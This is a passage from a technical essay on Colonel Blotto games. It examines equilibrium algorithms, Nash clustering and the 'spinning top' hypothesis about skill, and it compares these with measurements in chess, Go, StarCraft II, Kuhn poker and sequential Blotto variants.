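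For large games, Vu and colleagues avoid optimisation. Their algorithm draws a random number for each field, rescales the numbers to match the budget and rounds the running totals so that the units add up exactly. The number of steps per draw is proportional to K. The result is close to optimal when there are many fields and many units per field, but with few units per field the error can stay large however many fields there are.

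| Method | Result | Cost, ignoring logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahmadinejad and colleagues | Exact | N¹²K⁴ or N¹³K¹⁴, by different estimates |
| Behnezhad and colleagues | Exact | Linear program with about N²K constraints |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | Within ε | NK⁴/ε², when N is at most about K² |
| Kontogiannis and colleagues | Within ε | NK³/ε per player |
| Vu and colleagues | Error shrinks as the game grows | K per draw |

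Learning methods aren't a reliable way to count the allocations in optimal play. Multiplicative weights never reach zero, so after any number of rounds the average strategy still gives some probability to all 1,001 allocations, even (10,0,0,0,0). The count then depends on the threshold below which a probability is treated as zero.

Games with divisible budgets need different algorithms, because a solution in whole units may no longer be optimal once units can be split. An opponent who can play (2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 1.6) beats A, B and C by one field each. Making the units smaller doesn't always solve the problem. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) describes a game with two fields where a player can gain 1/12 of the total value by using amounts that aren't on the allowed grid, however fine the grid is.

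Bichler and Ghosh give the first algorithm that approximates an equilibrium of the divisible game to within ε for any two budgets and any field values, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. When the budgets and values are balanced enough, as they are with equal budgets and equally valued fields, they find an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of fields. Their method reduces the problem to choosing at most four random amounts that add up to the budget. For three fields, it can draw the allocation from a few line segments, while the allocations that respect the cap on each field fill a hexagon. Optimal play can therefore leave out nearly all of the permitted allocations even where it requires infinitely many.

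All these fast methods for finding Nash equilibria depend on the game being zero-sum or close to it. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, proved that if one player's gain need not be the other's loss, even approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The result holds with only two fields, and even if adding units to a field never lowers a player's payoff there.

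## Measuring the widening: Nash clusters and the spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues measured how Blotto widens before proposing a cause. They sorted the strategies of many games into groups of decreasing strength and counted the strategies in each group. The counts depend on the sorting method, which can be done by hand for small Blotto games.

### The Game of Skill hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that in the games people play for pleasure, practice helps players win, so a ranking by strength must explain most results. These games also have many styles of play that do about equally well on average but counter one another. The variety of styles is greatest at middling strength. It shrinks as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill, and it shrinks among the weakest players because there are few ways to lose to everybody. If height stands for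 strength and width for the amount of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top, with a bulge in the middle and a point at each end. They call a game with this shape a Game of Skill.

In the strictest version, the strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in the layers below it, so cycles occur only within a layer, and layer sizes rise and then fall from the strongest layer to the weakest. Any finite game fits this definition trivially if all its strategies form a single layer, while a game in which "beats" is strictly transitive has one layer per strategy. Most games don't split so cleanly. In Blotto with N = 5 and K = 3, even (5,0,0), which beats nothing, draws with (4,1,0). Czarnecki and colleagues therefore use a looser kind of layer, the Nash cluster.

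### Nash clustering

The procedure has three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the whole game. The strategies in its support form the first cluster.
2. Delete those strategies and find an equilibrium of the game that remains. Its support is the second cluster.
3. Repeat until no strategies are left.

When a game has several equilibria, the clusters depend on which one the solver returns. Czarnecki and colleagues always use the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which makes the result unique.

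They compare clusters using relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues defined in 2019 for populations of learning programs. The relative performance of group A against group B is the value of the game in which one player may use only strategies from A and the other only strategies from B. This value is the same whichever equilibrium a solver finds. If every strategy has a rating and payoffs are differences in ratings, relative performance equals the best rating in A minus the best rating in B. Adding strategies to a group never makes its performance worse.

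The theorem about Nash clusters is that an earlier cluster never has a negative relative performance against a later one. The proof is short:

1. Suppose cluster i comes before cluster j. When round i begins, the strategies of both are still in the game.
2. The equilibrium of round i guarantees an average of at least 0 against every strategy still in the game, and it uses only strategies from cluster i.
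3. A player who may use only cluster i can therefore average at least 0 against anything in cluster j.

The theorem compares whole clusters, so a single strategy from a later cluster can still beat one from an earlier cluster. This happens often in Blotto.

### The clusters for N = 5 and K = 3

This game has 21 allocations of five types. Removing the support of a maximum-entropy equilibrium always removes complete types, so the game that remains still has permutation symmetry, and Colonel Lotto payoffs are enough for every round. The table gives the average number of fields by which the row type wins when a player shuffles it:

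| | (3,2,0) | (3,1,1) | (2,2,1) | (4,1,0) | (5,0,0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3,2,0) | 0 | 0 | +1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| (3,1,1) | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | +1/3 | +1 |
| (2,2,1) | −1/3 | +1/3 | 0 | +2/3 | +1 |
| (4,1,0) | 0 | −1/3 | −2/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| (5,0,0) | −1/3 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |

In round one, the row for (3,2,0) has no negative entry, so shuffling (3,2,0) is optimal. Since (2,2,1) and (5,0,0) lose to it on average, no optimal strategy uses them. An equal mix of (3,2,0) and (3,1,1) is also optimal, so (3,1,1) is in the cluster too. The cluster excludes (4,1,0), because a mixture of these three types that included (4,1,0) would lose on average to (3,1,1). The first cluster therefore has 6 + 3 = 9 allocations.

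In round two, (2,2,1) beats both other remaining types on average, so its three rearrangements form the second cluster. The six rearrangements of (4,1,0) form the third cluster, and the three of (5,0,0) form the last.

Czarnecki and colleagues plot the size of each cluster against its average relative performance over all clusters, counting 0 for the cluster against itself. They also measure cycling by counting the cycles of length three that pass through each strategy. If a matrix has a 1 wherever the row strategy beats the column strategy and a 0 elsewhere, the diagonal of its third power gives these counts. Higher powers don't reliably count longer cycles, because they can also include walks that repeat a strategy along the way.

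| Cluster | Types | Allocations | Average relative performance | Three-cycles through each allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3,2,0), (3,1,1) | 9 | +0.42 | 12 and 8 |
| 2 | (2,2,1) | 3 | +0.33 | 6 |
| 3 | (4,1,0) | 6 | −0.17 | 10 |
| 4 | (5,0,0) | 3 | −0.58 | 0 |

The strongest cluster is the largest, and its (3,2,0) allocations are also the most cyclic by the second measure. But cluster size doesn't rise steadily with strength, since the second cluster is smaller than the third. Ranking by cluster also differs from ranking by average payoff against all allocations. The best type by that average is (2,2,1), at 0.29 compared with 0.10 for (3,2,0), but it is in the second cluster because (3,2,0) beats it.

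### The Blotto experiment

Czarnecki and colleagues ran the clustering on Blotto with N = 10 and K = 5, using the full list of 1,001 allocations, and also on the games with 5 units on three fields, 5 on five and 10 on three. They write that the clusters "keep increasing" in size towards higher levels of play. The exact sizes, from the same calculation by types, are:

| N | K | Allocations per cluster, strongest first | Types per cluster |
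| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 9, 3, 6, 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 51, 30, 40, 5 | 3, 1, 2, 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 48, 9, 6, 3 | 10, 2, 1, 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 381, 120, 20, 95, 60, 20, 180, 30, 90, 5 | 12, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 3, 1, 5, 1 |

The clusters grow at every step only in the game with 10 units on three fields. In all four games, the top cluster is much larger than any other, and this is the part of the 2020 finding that holds up. Below the top cluster, the sizes in the running example rise and fall without a trend, and the largest of these clusters is the seventh, with a size of 180. The 2020 plots may differ slightly from these figures, because the solver accepted a mixture as an equilibrium once no reply could gain more than 0.0001, on a scale where the largest payoff is 1.

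The ten clusters of the running example are:

| Cluster | Types | Allocations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | all 12 types with at most four units per field | 381 |
| 2 | (5,2,2,1,0), (5,3,2,0,0) | 120 |
| 3 | (5,2,1,1,1) | 20 |
| 4 | (6,2,1,1,0), (6,2,2,0,0), (6,1,1,1,1) | 95 |
| 5 | (5,3,1,1,0) | 60 |
| 6 | (7,1,1,1,0) | 20 |
| 7 | (5,4,1,0,0), (6,3,1,0,0), (7,2,1,0,0) | 180 |
| 8 | (8,1,1,0,0) | 30 |
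| 9 | (5,5,0,0,0), (6,4,0,0,0), (7,3,0,0,0), (8,2,0,0,0), (9,1,0,0,0) | 90 |
| 10 | (10,0,0,0,0) | 5 |

After round one, every remaining allocation has five or more units on some field. Among these, a shuffled (5,2,2,1,0) never loses on average, and the only other type that draws with it is (5,3,2,0,0). An even mix of the two is also optimal, so both go into the second cluster. Once those are removed, (5,2,1,1,1) beats every remaining type on average and forms a cluster alone. Large clusters appear wherever several types draw with one another. For example, the five types in the ninth cluster draw with one another because each puts all its units on two fields.

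### The comparison games

Czarnecki and colleagues ran the same procedure on several artificial games, and we can work out what the clusters must be for most of them.

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium uses all three throws, so there is one cluster and the plot is a single point.

The Elo game has 1,000 players with random ratings between 0 and 2,000. The highest-rated remaining player is favored against all the others, so each round removes exactly one player. This gives 1,000 clusters of one player each, which form a thin pole with no bulge.

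The disc game's strategies are 1,000 random points in a disc, and one point's advantage over another depends on the angle between them and their distances from the centre. A mixture is optimal when the average position of its points is the centre. Since the points surround the centre, each belongs to some optimal mixture. The maximum-entropy equilibrium therefore uses all 1,000, so they form a single Nash cluster.

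The noisy Elo games are the most relevant to Blotto. Czarnecki and colleagues added independent random noise to every payoff in the Elo game, at three noise levels. They report that the noise makes the clusters grow significantly along the strength axis, and they list these games, along with Blotto, as not being Games of Skill. Symmetry can't be responsible for this growth, because nothing in a noisy Elo game is interchangeable.

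A game with random payoffs shows the effect more clearly. By Brandl's theorem, the equilibrium of a random symmetric game uses half of the strategies on average. Whether a given set of strategies is the support depends only on payoffs that involve that set. The payoffs among the remaining strategies are therefore still random, and the next round again removes about half. With 1,000 strategies, the clusters contain about 500, then 250, then 125, and so on. Random payoffs thus produce a profile that is widest at the top, even though the game has no fields to rearrange.

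A bulge in the middle needs another explanation. In an appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues construct a random Game of Skill, in which each strategy has a normally distributed rating and the payoff is the difference in ratings plus noise. They prove that if every noise term is smaller than α/2, the ratings within a cluster differ by at most α. Each cluster can therefore only contain strategies from a narrow band of ratings, and the middle bands contain the most strategies. The bulge thus partly reflects which strategies are in the table. The Blotto table lists every allocation, so this isn't a concern there, but for larger games the researchers had to choose a sample.

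### What a different solver would show

Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum-entropy rule might produce "unnecessarily 'heavy' tops". They add that the smallest-entropy equilibria would be equally valid and give more pointed tops. They prefer maximum entropy because it always gives the same answer.

The definition of Nash clustering accepts any equilibrium in each round, and in Blotto the choice of equilibrium greatly affects the clusters. The permutations of (4,3,2,1,0) divide into 24 groups of cyclic shifts. Each group is enough for optimal play in the full game, so it is still enough after other groups have been removed. A solver could therefore return the 24 groups one after another, as separate clusters of five allocations, before any other allocation. The clusters have a relative performance of 0 against one another, so their order does not reflect strength.

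A solver that always chose the smallest support would put three allocations in the first cluster instead of 381, such as A = (0,2,4,0,4), B = (2,4,0,2,2) and C = (4,0,2,4,0). Reversing each of these gives three different allocations that also suffice for optimal play, so the second cluster would need at most three too. The plot would have a long, thin stem of equally strong clusters instead of one very wide layer. The lower clusters would also shrink. For example, the five rearrangements of (10,0,0,0,0) all draw with one another, so each would be its own cluster. The disc game changes in the same way, since any three points around the centre make an equilibrium.

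Clustering by smallest-support equilibria wouldn't be more accurate, because these equilibria aren't unique and they put equally safe allocations into different clusters. The size of the largest support is the number of allocations a player may use in optimal play. The 2020 explanation, however, is about how many a player must use, which is the size of the smallest support, 3.

Counting a support has two other weaknesses. One is that the count can change abruptly. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) gives a game with four strategies and an adjustable payoff t. When t = 0, optimal play uses only the first two strategies. For any t above 0, however small, the only optimal strategy also uses the third. The size of a cluster can therefore depend on payoff differences far smaller than the error in payoffs that researchers estimate from sampled matches.

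The other weakness is that copies of a strategy make a cluster larger. If rock-paper-scissors had two identical versions of scissors, the maximum-entropy equilibrium would split the probability of scissors equally between them, as Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2018. Ratings that use this equilibrium don't change, but the cluster grows from three strategies to four. According to *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), copies can change even the ratings outside two-player zero-sum games. Czarnecki and colleagues deleted exact duplicates from their sampled games. Blotto has no exact duplicates, but its allocations are highly redundant in a wider sense. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced this sense in 2019, calling a strategy redundant if it gets the same results as some mixture of others. The payoff table for the running example has rank at most 50, so the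 381 allocations in the top cluster differ from one another in at most 50 independent ways.

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed effective diversity, a measure that doesn't count strategies. It is the average amount by which strategies in the equilibrium beat one another, counting losses and draws as 0. It too depends on the equilibrium. In the running example, effective diversity is 1/3 for A, B and C and 0.8 for five cyclic shifts of (4,3,2,1,0).

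### Rearrangements and the size of the top cluster

Under the maximum-entropy rule, the top cluster is wide. The 2020 explanation attributes this width to the rearrangements that optimal play must include. If these were the main cause, strong types should have more rearrangements than weak ones, or the top cluster should shrink when each type is counted only once.

In the running example, types in the top cluster have slightly fewer rearrangements on average than the rest. The second, fifth and seventh clusters have the highest average, 60. Only the extreme bottom is narrow because of too few rearrangements, since (10,0,0,0,0) has five.

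Counting types instead of allocations amounts to clustering Colonel Lotto, where rearrangements don't exist. In all four games, the top cluster's share of the types is close to its share of the allocations:

| N | K | Top cluster's share of allocations | Top cluster's share of types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 5 | 5 | 40% | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 5 | 38% | 40% |

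Permutation symmetry multiplies the size of the clusters at every level by roughly similar factors, so the top would be the widest part even without it. The top's width comes from draws, because the maximum-entropy rule puts every allocation that breaks even against optimal play into one cluster.

### The reviewers' objections

The three reviewers of Czarnecki and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, raised doubts about the measurement that also apply to Blotto. The first asked whether a table of randomly chosen winners would give the same bell shape, since the share of opponents each strategy beats would follow a binomial distribution.

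In a table of random winners, the two measures peak in different places. A strategy with w wins and l losses lies on at most w × l three-cycles, because each cycle through it needs one opponent it beats and one that beats it. About half of these pairs complete a cycle when winners are random, so the count is highest for strategies that win half their games and falls to 0 for those that win or lose every game. A bell shape in the three-cycle plot is therefore weak evidence of anything special. Nash clusters in a random table are widest at the top. The reviewer also objected that the paper had no theory of how much cycling to expect at each level. The appendix on random Games of Skill, which the reviewer had missed at first, partly answers this.

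The second reviewer asked how well the fitted curves matched the data, since some looked close and others, such as the one for StarCraft II, did not. The curve is a skewed bell with five adjustable parameters, and three of the four Blotto games have only four clusters, so a good fit for those three would be uninformative.

The third reviewer doubted the lower half of the spinning top because the researchers had filled it by including programs that try to lose, which nobody would build in practice. This reviewer also found it hard to imagine a game of skill with any other shape, which would make the hypothesis close to empty. The first objection doesn't apply to Blotto, because its weak allocations are part of the game and its bottom cluster is narrow. Blotto differs from the spinning top only at the upper end.

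The conference's summary of the discussion called the paper by Czarnecki and colleagues borderline. One reviewer still opposed publication, but the conference accepted the paper because it offered a new perspective that might prompt further work.

### Later measurements

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reused the method, applying Nash clustering and three-cycle counts to games between human players. Both measures produced a spinning-top shape in every year studied, with the most cycling at ratings between about 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) used the same two measures for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

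Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) used a different method in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*. They represented each game as a network with arrows from each strategy to those that beat it. They summarised each network by statistics such as the number of three-cycles and drew a map with similar games close together. The Blotto games, which ranged from 5 units on three fields to 10 units on five, formed one group, far from the games with strong rankings. Like the 2020 explanation, the paper attributes Blotto's cycles to the permutations of each allocation. This is largely right about why cycles exist, but the statistics describe a game as a whole and don't show whether the cycles are among its strong or its weak strategies.

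Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, tested for transitivity without using equilibria. They break a payoff table into a sum of disc games and prove that at most one of these can be transitive. If the largest one is, they call the whole game transitive. To check this, they plot each strategy as a point. If the points surround the origin, the disc game is cyclic. In the payoff tables from 2020, the points didn't surround the origin in the games that researchers regard as mostly transitive, such as Go. Disc games improved predictions of unseen results much more for games like Blotto than for other games. The method doesn't require choosing between equilibria, but it too classifies the whole game rather than each level of strength.

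The disc games of Strang and colleagues show that a game with many strategies can have a simple payoff structure. With 75 units on three fields, the maximum-entropy top cluster contains 1,951 of the 2,926 allocations, while 25 allocations are enough for optimal play. Six disc games reproduce about 90% of the payoff table, and twelve reproduce at least 95%. As the number of units N grows, the number of disc games needed levels off, whereas the top cluster keeps growing with the square of N. Permutation symmetry widens the top cluster, but it affects the disc games differently, by making them come in sets of three equally important games. Because the three are tied, the data alone can't determine how to divide the structure among them.

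## What differs in ordered, sequential games

The last part of the 2020 explanation is a contrast with the games people play, which Czarnecki and colleagues describe as "almost always ordered, sequential, in nature". These words cover three features that don't always occur together:

- Players move at different times, and swapping two moves usually changes the game.
- Players see earlier moves before they choose the next one.
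- Nothing is hidden, so there are no concealed cards and players never choose at the same moment. Game theorists call this perfect information.

Chess, Go and Tic-Tac-Toe have all three features, and Blotto has none. Perfect information guarantees that players don't need to randomise, but they may need to in a game that has ordered, visible moves without perfect information.

### Solving a game from its last move

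Suppose that in the running example, with N = 10 and K = 5, one player chooses an allocation and shows it to the other, who then replies. Backward induction finds the best play by starting from the last move:

1. The second player picks the best reply to the allocation on show. As against any known allocation, this scores +3 if the fullest field holds four or more units and +2 if it holds three. Against (2,2,2,2,2), no reply scores more than +1.
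2. The first player expects the best reply and so chooses the allocation that loses least, which is (2,2,2,2,2).

The first player therefore loses by one field when both play well. Czarnecki and colleagues balance turn-based games by having each pair play twice and swap who goes first. A pure strategy then consists of an opening allocation and a reply to each of the 1,001 possible openings. Opening with (2,2,2,2,2) and always making the best reply is optimal, because this strategy loses one game by at most one field and wins the other by at least one.

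The same method solves any finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information. If every possible move from a position leads to a position with a known result, the player to move picks the best one, which determines the result of the current position. Repeating this eventually determines the result of the starting position. Randomising never helps, because the opponent sees the actual move before replying. Every such game therefore has an optimal pure strategy, and its top can be a single strategy.

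In this version of Blotto, the fields are still interchangeable, yet nobody needs to mix.

Whether the top looks narrow still depends on how strategies are counted. Under the maximum-entropy rule, the first Nash cluster contains every pure strategy that some optimal mixture uses. In the two-move game, an optimal player must open with (2,2,2,2,2) and must answer that opening with one of the 80 allocations that beat it. After any other opening, the best reply wins by at least two fields, while a margin of one is enough. An optimal player can therefore make any reply to such an opening, provided it is rare enough. The first cluster then contains 80 × 1,001¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, or about one in 12,500 of all strategies in the game. Perfect information makes a single best strategy possible, but the 2020 counting method can still give an enormous top.

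### How sequence creates cycles

Players who can see each other's moves can use them as signals, which makes long cycles possible. For example, three chess players, Ann, Bob and Carol, could recognise one another by their opening moves. If Ann always resigns to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Ann, their results form a cycle that doesn't depend on how well any of them plays.

Czarnecki and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Choosing among four moves, for example, sends two bits. Let M be 2ⁿ rounded down to a whole number. The theorem states that, for any M × M table of wins, draws and losses, the game has M pure strategies that produce exactly those results against one another. (The table must be consistent, so that i beats j whenever j loses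 to i.) The proof constructs the strategies:

1. Number the strategies. A player who uses strategy i opens with moves that spell out i in binary code.
2. Each player works out the other's number from these moves and looks up the result in the table.
3. Every result is still possible, so both players follow the first sequence of moves, in an ordering fixed in advance, that leads to it.

For a cycle of length M, the table can have each strategy beat all the earlier ones, except that the first beats the last.

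The number n is calculated backward from the end of the game, as in backward induction. Positions from which a win or a loss is no longer possible contribute zero bits. At any earlier position, the player to move chooses a set of k moves to use as signals. The total from that position is log₂ k bits plus the number of bits the players can still send from the worst of the resulting positions. Using fewer signals now may give a larger total if it lets the players send more bits later.

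For Tic-Tac-Toe, the result is 5.58 bits, so every possible 47 × 47 table of results occurs among some set of its strategies. Go is too large for the full calculation, but a lower bound comes from games in which Black and White each fill their own half of the board, which has 180 points, and leave the centre point empty. The board looks the same after these 360 moves whatever order the players chose, so they can communicate only through that order. Each player has 180! possible orders, enough to send more than 1,000 bits. Black then either resigns or wins by playing at the centre. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with more than 300 digits. For video games such as StarCraft, a similar argument gives at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes if players make 60 harmless movements a second.

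In a game with a single simultaneous move, such as rock-paper-scissors or Blotto, n is 0 because the first choice already decides the result. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any cycles in Blotto, where cycles come from trade-offs between fields. The 2020 contrast is backwards in this respect, because sequence is a source of cycles, and in Go the order of moves carries the message.

The theorem gives only a lower bound. Czarnecki and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which a single bit starts at 0. On each turn, a player can flip the bit, leave it alone, or end the game by guessing its value, and wins if the guess is right. With three turns per player, the game is 2-bit communicative, so the theorem guarantees only 4 × 4 tables. The game has 161 pure strategies, few enough to analyse without sampling, and its largest Nash cluster has size 40. They report that the game's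 profile is shaped like a spinning top.

The strategies in the theorem's cycles are weak, because each of them deliberately loses to certain opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the thick middle of the spinning top, above strategies that always try to lose, and accept that people are unlikely to play them. A reviewer of their paper objected that the construction works in almost any sequential game, even one with random results at the end. It therefore can't explain what makes some games enjoyable, and it doesn't show how much cycling remains among strong strategies.

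To examine strong play more directly, the researchers recalculated n for Tic-Tac-Toe players who search a fixed number of moves ahead, from 0 to 9, and play perfectly once the search reaches the end of the game. From that point their moves are fixed and can't carry a message. As the search gets deeper, n falls rapidly, and it also changes when players may use only good first moves. Cycles might disappear among the strongest players because a player who must find the best move has little freedom left for signalling. But a falling lower bound doesn't prove that the cycles disappear.

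### Measurements on real games

Tic-Tac-Toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ pure strategies that behave differently, so nobody can list them as one can list 1,001 Blotto allocations. Czarnecki and colleagues instead built 2,000 computer players for each of eight board games, including small versions of Go and Hex:

| Type of player | Settings | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches ahead and tries to win | up to 9 moves ahead, 50 random seeds each, two versions | 950 |
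| Searches ahead and tries to lose | 1 to 9 moves ahead, 50 random seeds each, two versions | 900 |
| Estimates moves from simulated games | 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations, 50 random seeds each | 150 |

They played every pair against each other twice, swapping who went first, and removed players with identical results, which left about 1,000 players per game. In all eight games, and in StarCraft II, they report that Nash clusters are largest among players of medium strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest players.

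Part of that shape comes from how the researchers chose the players. In one version of the searching player, the random seed matters only when the search doesn't reach the end of the game. Tic-Tac-Toe never lasts more than nine moves, so a nine-move search always reaches the end, and all 50 seeds should give the same player. Removing duplicates therefore left one player at the strongest setting, but could leave up to 50 random players at the weakest. The same happens at the bottom, among players who search nine moves ahead for a way to lose. In Tic-Tac-Toe, this method would produce narrow ends whatever the shape of the full game. The argument is weaker for games such as Connect Four, where a nine-move search often doesn't reach the end.

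The widening in Blotto therefore comes from a table of all allocations, while the narrowing in the board games comes from a table of selected players. This difference can matter a lot. In the two-move version of Blotto, the full table has a very large top cluster even though a single strategy is optimal.

In Go on a 3 × 3 board, the strongest clusters still contained more than one player. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute this to the game's symmetries and conclude that even here a player "still needs some diversity of play styles". A square board has eight symmetries, counting rotations and reflections, and any rotated or reflected copy of an optimal strategy is also optimal. But Go has perfect information, so a player needs only one of these copies. Players need several styles only if the sample contains no perfect player. If it does contain one, the cluster has several members because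 the maximum-entropy rule includes every equally good player.

For StarCraft II, the researchers used 900 players from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, instead of building their own. They had expected only the upper half of a spinning top, because no AlphaStar player tries to lose. The lower half appeared anyway, because the training system had repeatedly trained new players to beat all the earlier ones, and the earliest never learned to defend themselves. The researchers therefore describe the result as the geometry of AlphaStar's population, which may differ from that of StarCraft II. The narrow top is still interesting because perfect information can't be the reason for it, as StarCraft players act at the same time and see only part of the map.

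People may play differently from programs. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* gives the example of Stockfish, a strong chess program that imitates weak human players badly even when it searches only a few moves ahead. The paper therefore uses games between people on two internet servers, including 120,000 games a month sampled from the larger one, Lichess. Each "strategy" in its table is a band of ratings, and the payoff between two bands is the average result of their games, including games with each side as White. The spinning top mentioned earlier, which bulges at ratings between 1300 and 1700, comes from this table.

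The method itself makes this shape more likely. If a pair of rating bands had no games between them, the researchers filled in the result that the ratings predict. These predictions never contain cycles, so the table is close to transitive wherever games are scarce, as they are at very high and very low ratings. The bulge is at the ratings where most people play. The paper suggests that players get stuck there because they meet many opposing styles, but the bulge may be partly due to there being more real data at those ratings. Averaging over the many people in a rating band can also hide cycles between individual styles at any level.

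*JiangJun* also reports a spinning-top structure for Chinese chess. Both chess and Chinese chess are games of perfect information, so neither result can separate the effect of sequential moves from the effect of having no hidden information.

### Games that have only some of the features

Several games have ordered, visible moves but hide something:

| Game | What players can't see when they move | Optimal pure strategy? |
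| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, Go, Tic-Tac-Toe | nothing | yes |
| Blotto, one player after the other | nothing | yes |
| Blotto, one field after the other (N = 10, K = 5) | the opponent's current bid | no |
| Goofspiel | the opponent's current bid | no |
| Kuhn poker | the opponent's card | no |
| Blotto, all fields at once (N = 10, K = 5) | the opponent's allocation | no |

Kuhn poker is a miniature poker game with three cards, such as a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip into the pot, receives one card, and can then bet another chip or pass. The players act in turn and see every bet, but not each other's cards.

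Suppose the first player passes with a queen and the second player bets. The second player always bets with a king, and bets with a jack with probability b, as a bluff. If the first player calls the bet, they lose two chips to a king and win two from a jack. If they fold, they lose one. Calling and folding are equally good when

(−2 + 2b) / (1 + b) = −1

which gives b = 1/3. If the second player never bluffs, the first player always folds a queen, and bluffing would then pay. If the second player always bluffs, the first player always calls. The second player therefore has to bluff at random, a third of the time.

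Czarnecki and colleagues report that Kuhn poker "seems to exhibit analogous geometry to Blotto game". Kuhn poker lacks Blotto's permutation symmetry, since a king always beats a jack, so this is evidence that hidden information can produce the same shape without interchangeable fields. The measurement is rough, however, because they averaged only 100 simulated games per pair instead of computing exact payoffs from the six possible deals. With one or two chips at stake in each game, the typical error is 0.1 to 0.2 chips, while the second player's advantage under best play is 1/18, or about 0.06. Such noise enlarges clusters by itself, as in the noisy Elo games. Their formula for balancing the two roles also seems to pair each of the 64 first-player policies with just one of the 64 second-player policies, omitting most combinations. One reviewer thought the game too short to be a fair test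 of sequence and suggested comparing random sequential games of increasing length, but the published paper doesn't include that experiment.

In Goofspiel, a card game from the 1930s, each of two players holds the 13 cards of one suit. The cards of a third suit are the prizes, worth 1 to 13 points, and the players turn them up one at a time. For each prize, both players secretly choose a card, and the higher card wins it. Both cards then leave the game. The rounds come in order, the players see all earlier bids, and all the prizes have different values, so the game has no symmetry that would make its rounds interchangeable.

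No pure strategy is safe in Goofspiel. An opponent who can predict every bid answers each card with the next higher one, and the king with the ace. This wins 12 of the 13 prizes and at least 78 of the 91 points. Mathematicians have computed a mixed-strategy equilibrium by working backward from the last round. Because the players bid simultaneously, this variant of backward induction requires solving a small simultaneous game at each position instead of picking the best move.

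### Blotto in sequence

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to make Blotto sequential. The players can allocate their budgets one after the other, or the fields can be contested one at a time.

Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied a defender who divides limited resources among several sites before an attacker decides where to strike, as when a state prepares for terrorism. This game always has a very simple equilibrium, which Powell contrasts with the complicated mixed equilibria of many simultaneous Blotto games. The attacker sees the defences, so the defender gains nothing by being unpredictable. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* studies a version in which the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each site, and still finds an essentially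 unique equilibrium.

When the fields come up one at a time, both players usually bid on the current field at the same moment and then see the result. Take the running example with these rules and the usual payoff. An opponent who knows a player's pure strategy can always win by one field:

1. The opponent copies the player's bids until the player puts two or more units on one of the first three fields. The opponent puts nothing there, which saves at least two units, then outbids the player by one on each of the next two fields and copies the rest. This wins two fields and loses one.
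2. If the player never puts more than one unit on any of the first three fields, the opponent copies the first two bids and outbids the player by one on the third. The player then has at least seven units for the last two fields, and the opponent has one fewer. The opponent wins the fourth field by one unit if that is affordable. If it isn't, the opponent puts nothing there and wins the fifth, where the player has at most one unit left. Either way, the opponent wins at least one of the last two fields and is ahead by at least one field overall.

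Every pure strategy loses to another pure strategy, so optimal play must be random even though players bid on the fields in order and see all earlier bids.

Several papers nevertheless find simple, predictable equilibria when players contest the fields one at a time. These papers use a different rule for winning a field, in which spending more improves a player's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. A common version is the lottery rule, under which a player who spends x against y wins with probability x/(x + y).

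Klumpp and Konrad (2018), in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, analysed contests with an odd number of battles in which the first player to win a majority wins everything, as in a tennis match. Players have fixed budgets, and before each battle they know the earlier results and how much the opponent has left. In equilibrium, both players spend the same share of their original budget on every battle they reach, whoever is ahead. Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon (2019) published the result in a journal as *The dynamics of majoritarian Blotto games*.

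Saving resources for the last battle is neither better nor worse than spending them early. The last battle decides the contest if the players reach it, but in a best-of-five contest between equal players, they reach it only if the first four battles split two to two, which has probability 3/8. The first battle always takes place, but its result matters only if the other four would split two to two, which also has probability 3/8.

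The proof uses backward induction:

1. In the last battle, both players spend everything they have left.
2. Suppose that an even split is an equilibrium in all shorter contests, and that the opponent spends c on each battle. A player plans to spend a + h on one of the next two battles and a − h on the other.
3. Under the lottery rule, the player wins both with probability (a² − h²) / ((a + c)² − h²) and loses both with probability c² / ((a + c)² − h²). Reducing h to 0 raises the first probability and lowers the second, so the player should spend the same on both.

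Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the strategies of different equilibria are interchangeable, so every equilibrium strategy must be a best reply to an even split. The only best reply to an even split is another even split. The proof works for any rule under which the chance of winning changes smoothly and extra resources have sufficiently diminishing returns. It doesn't cover the rule that the player with more units wins, because one extra unit can then turn a certain loss into a certain win.

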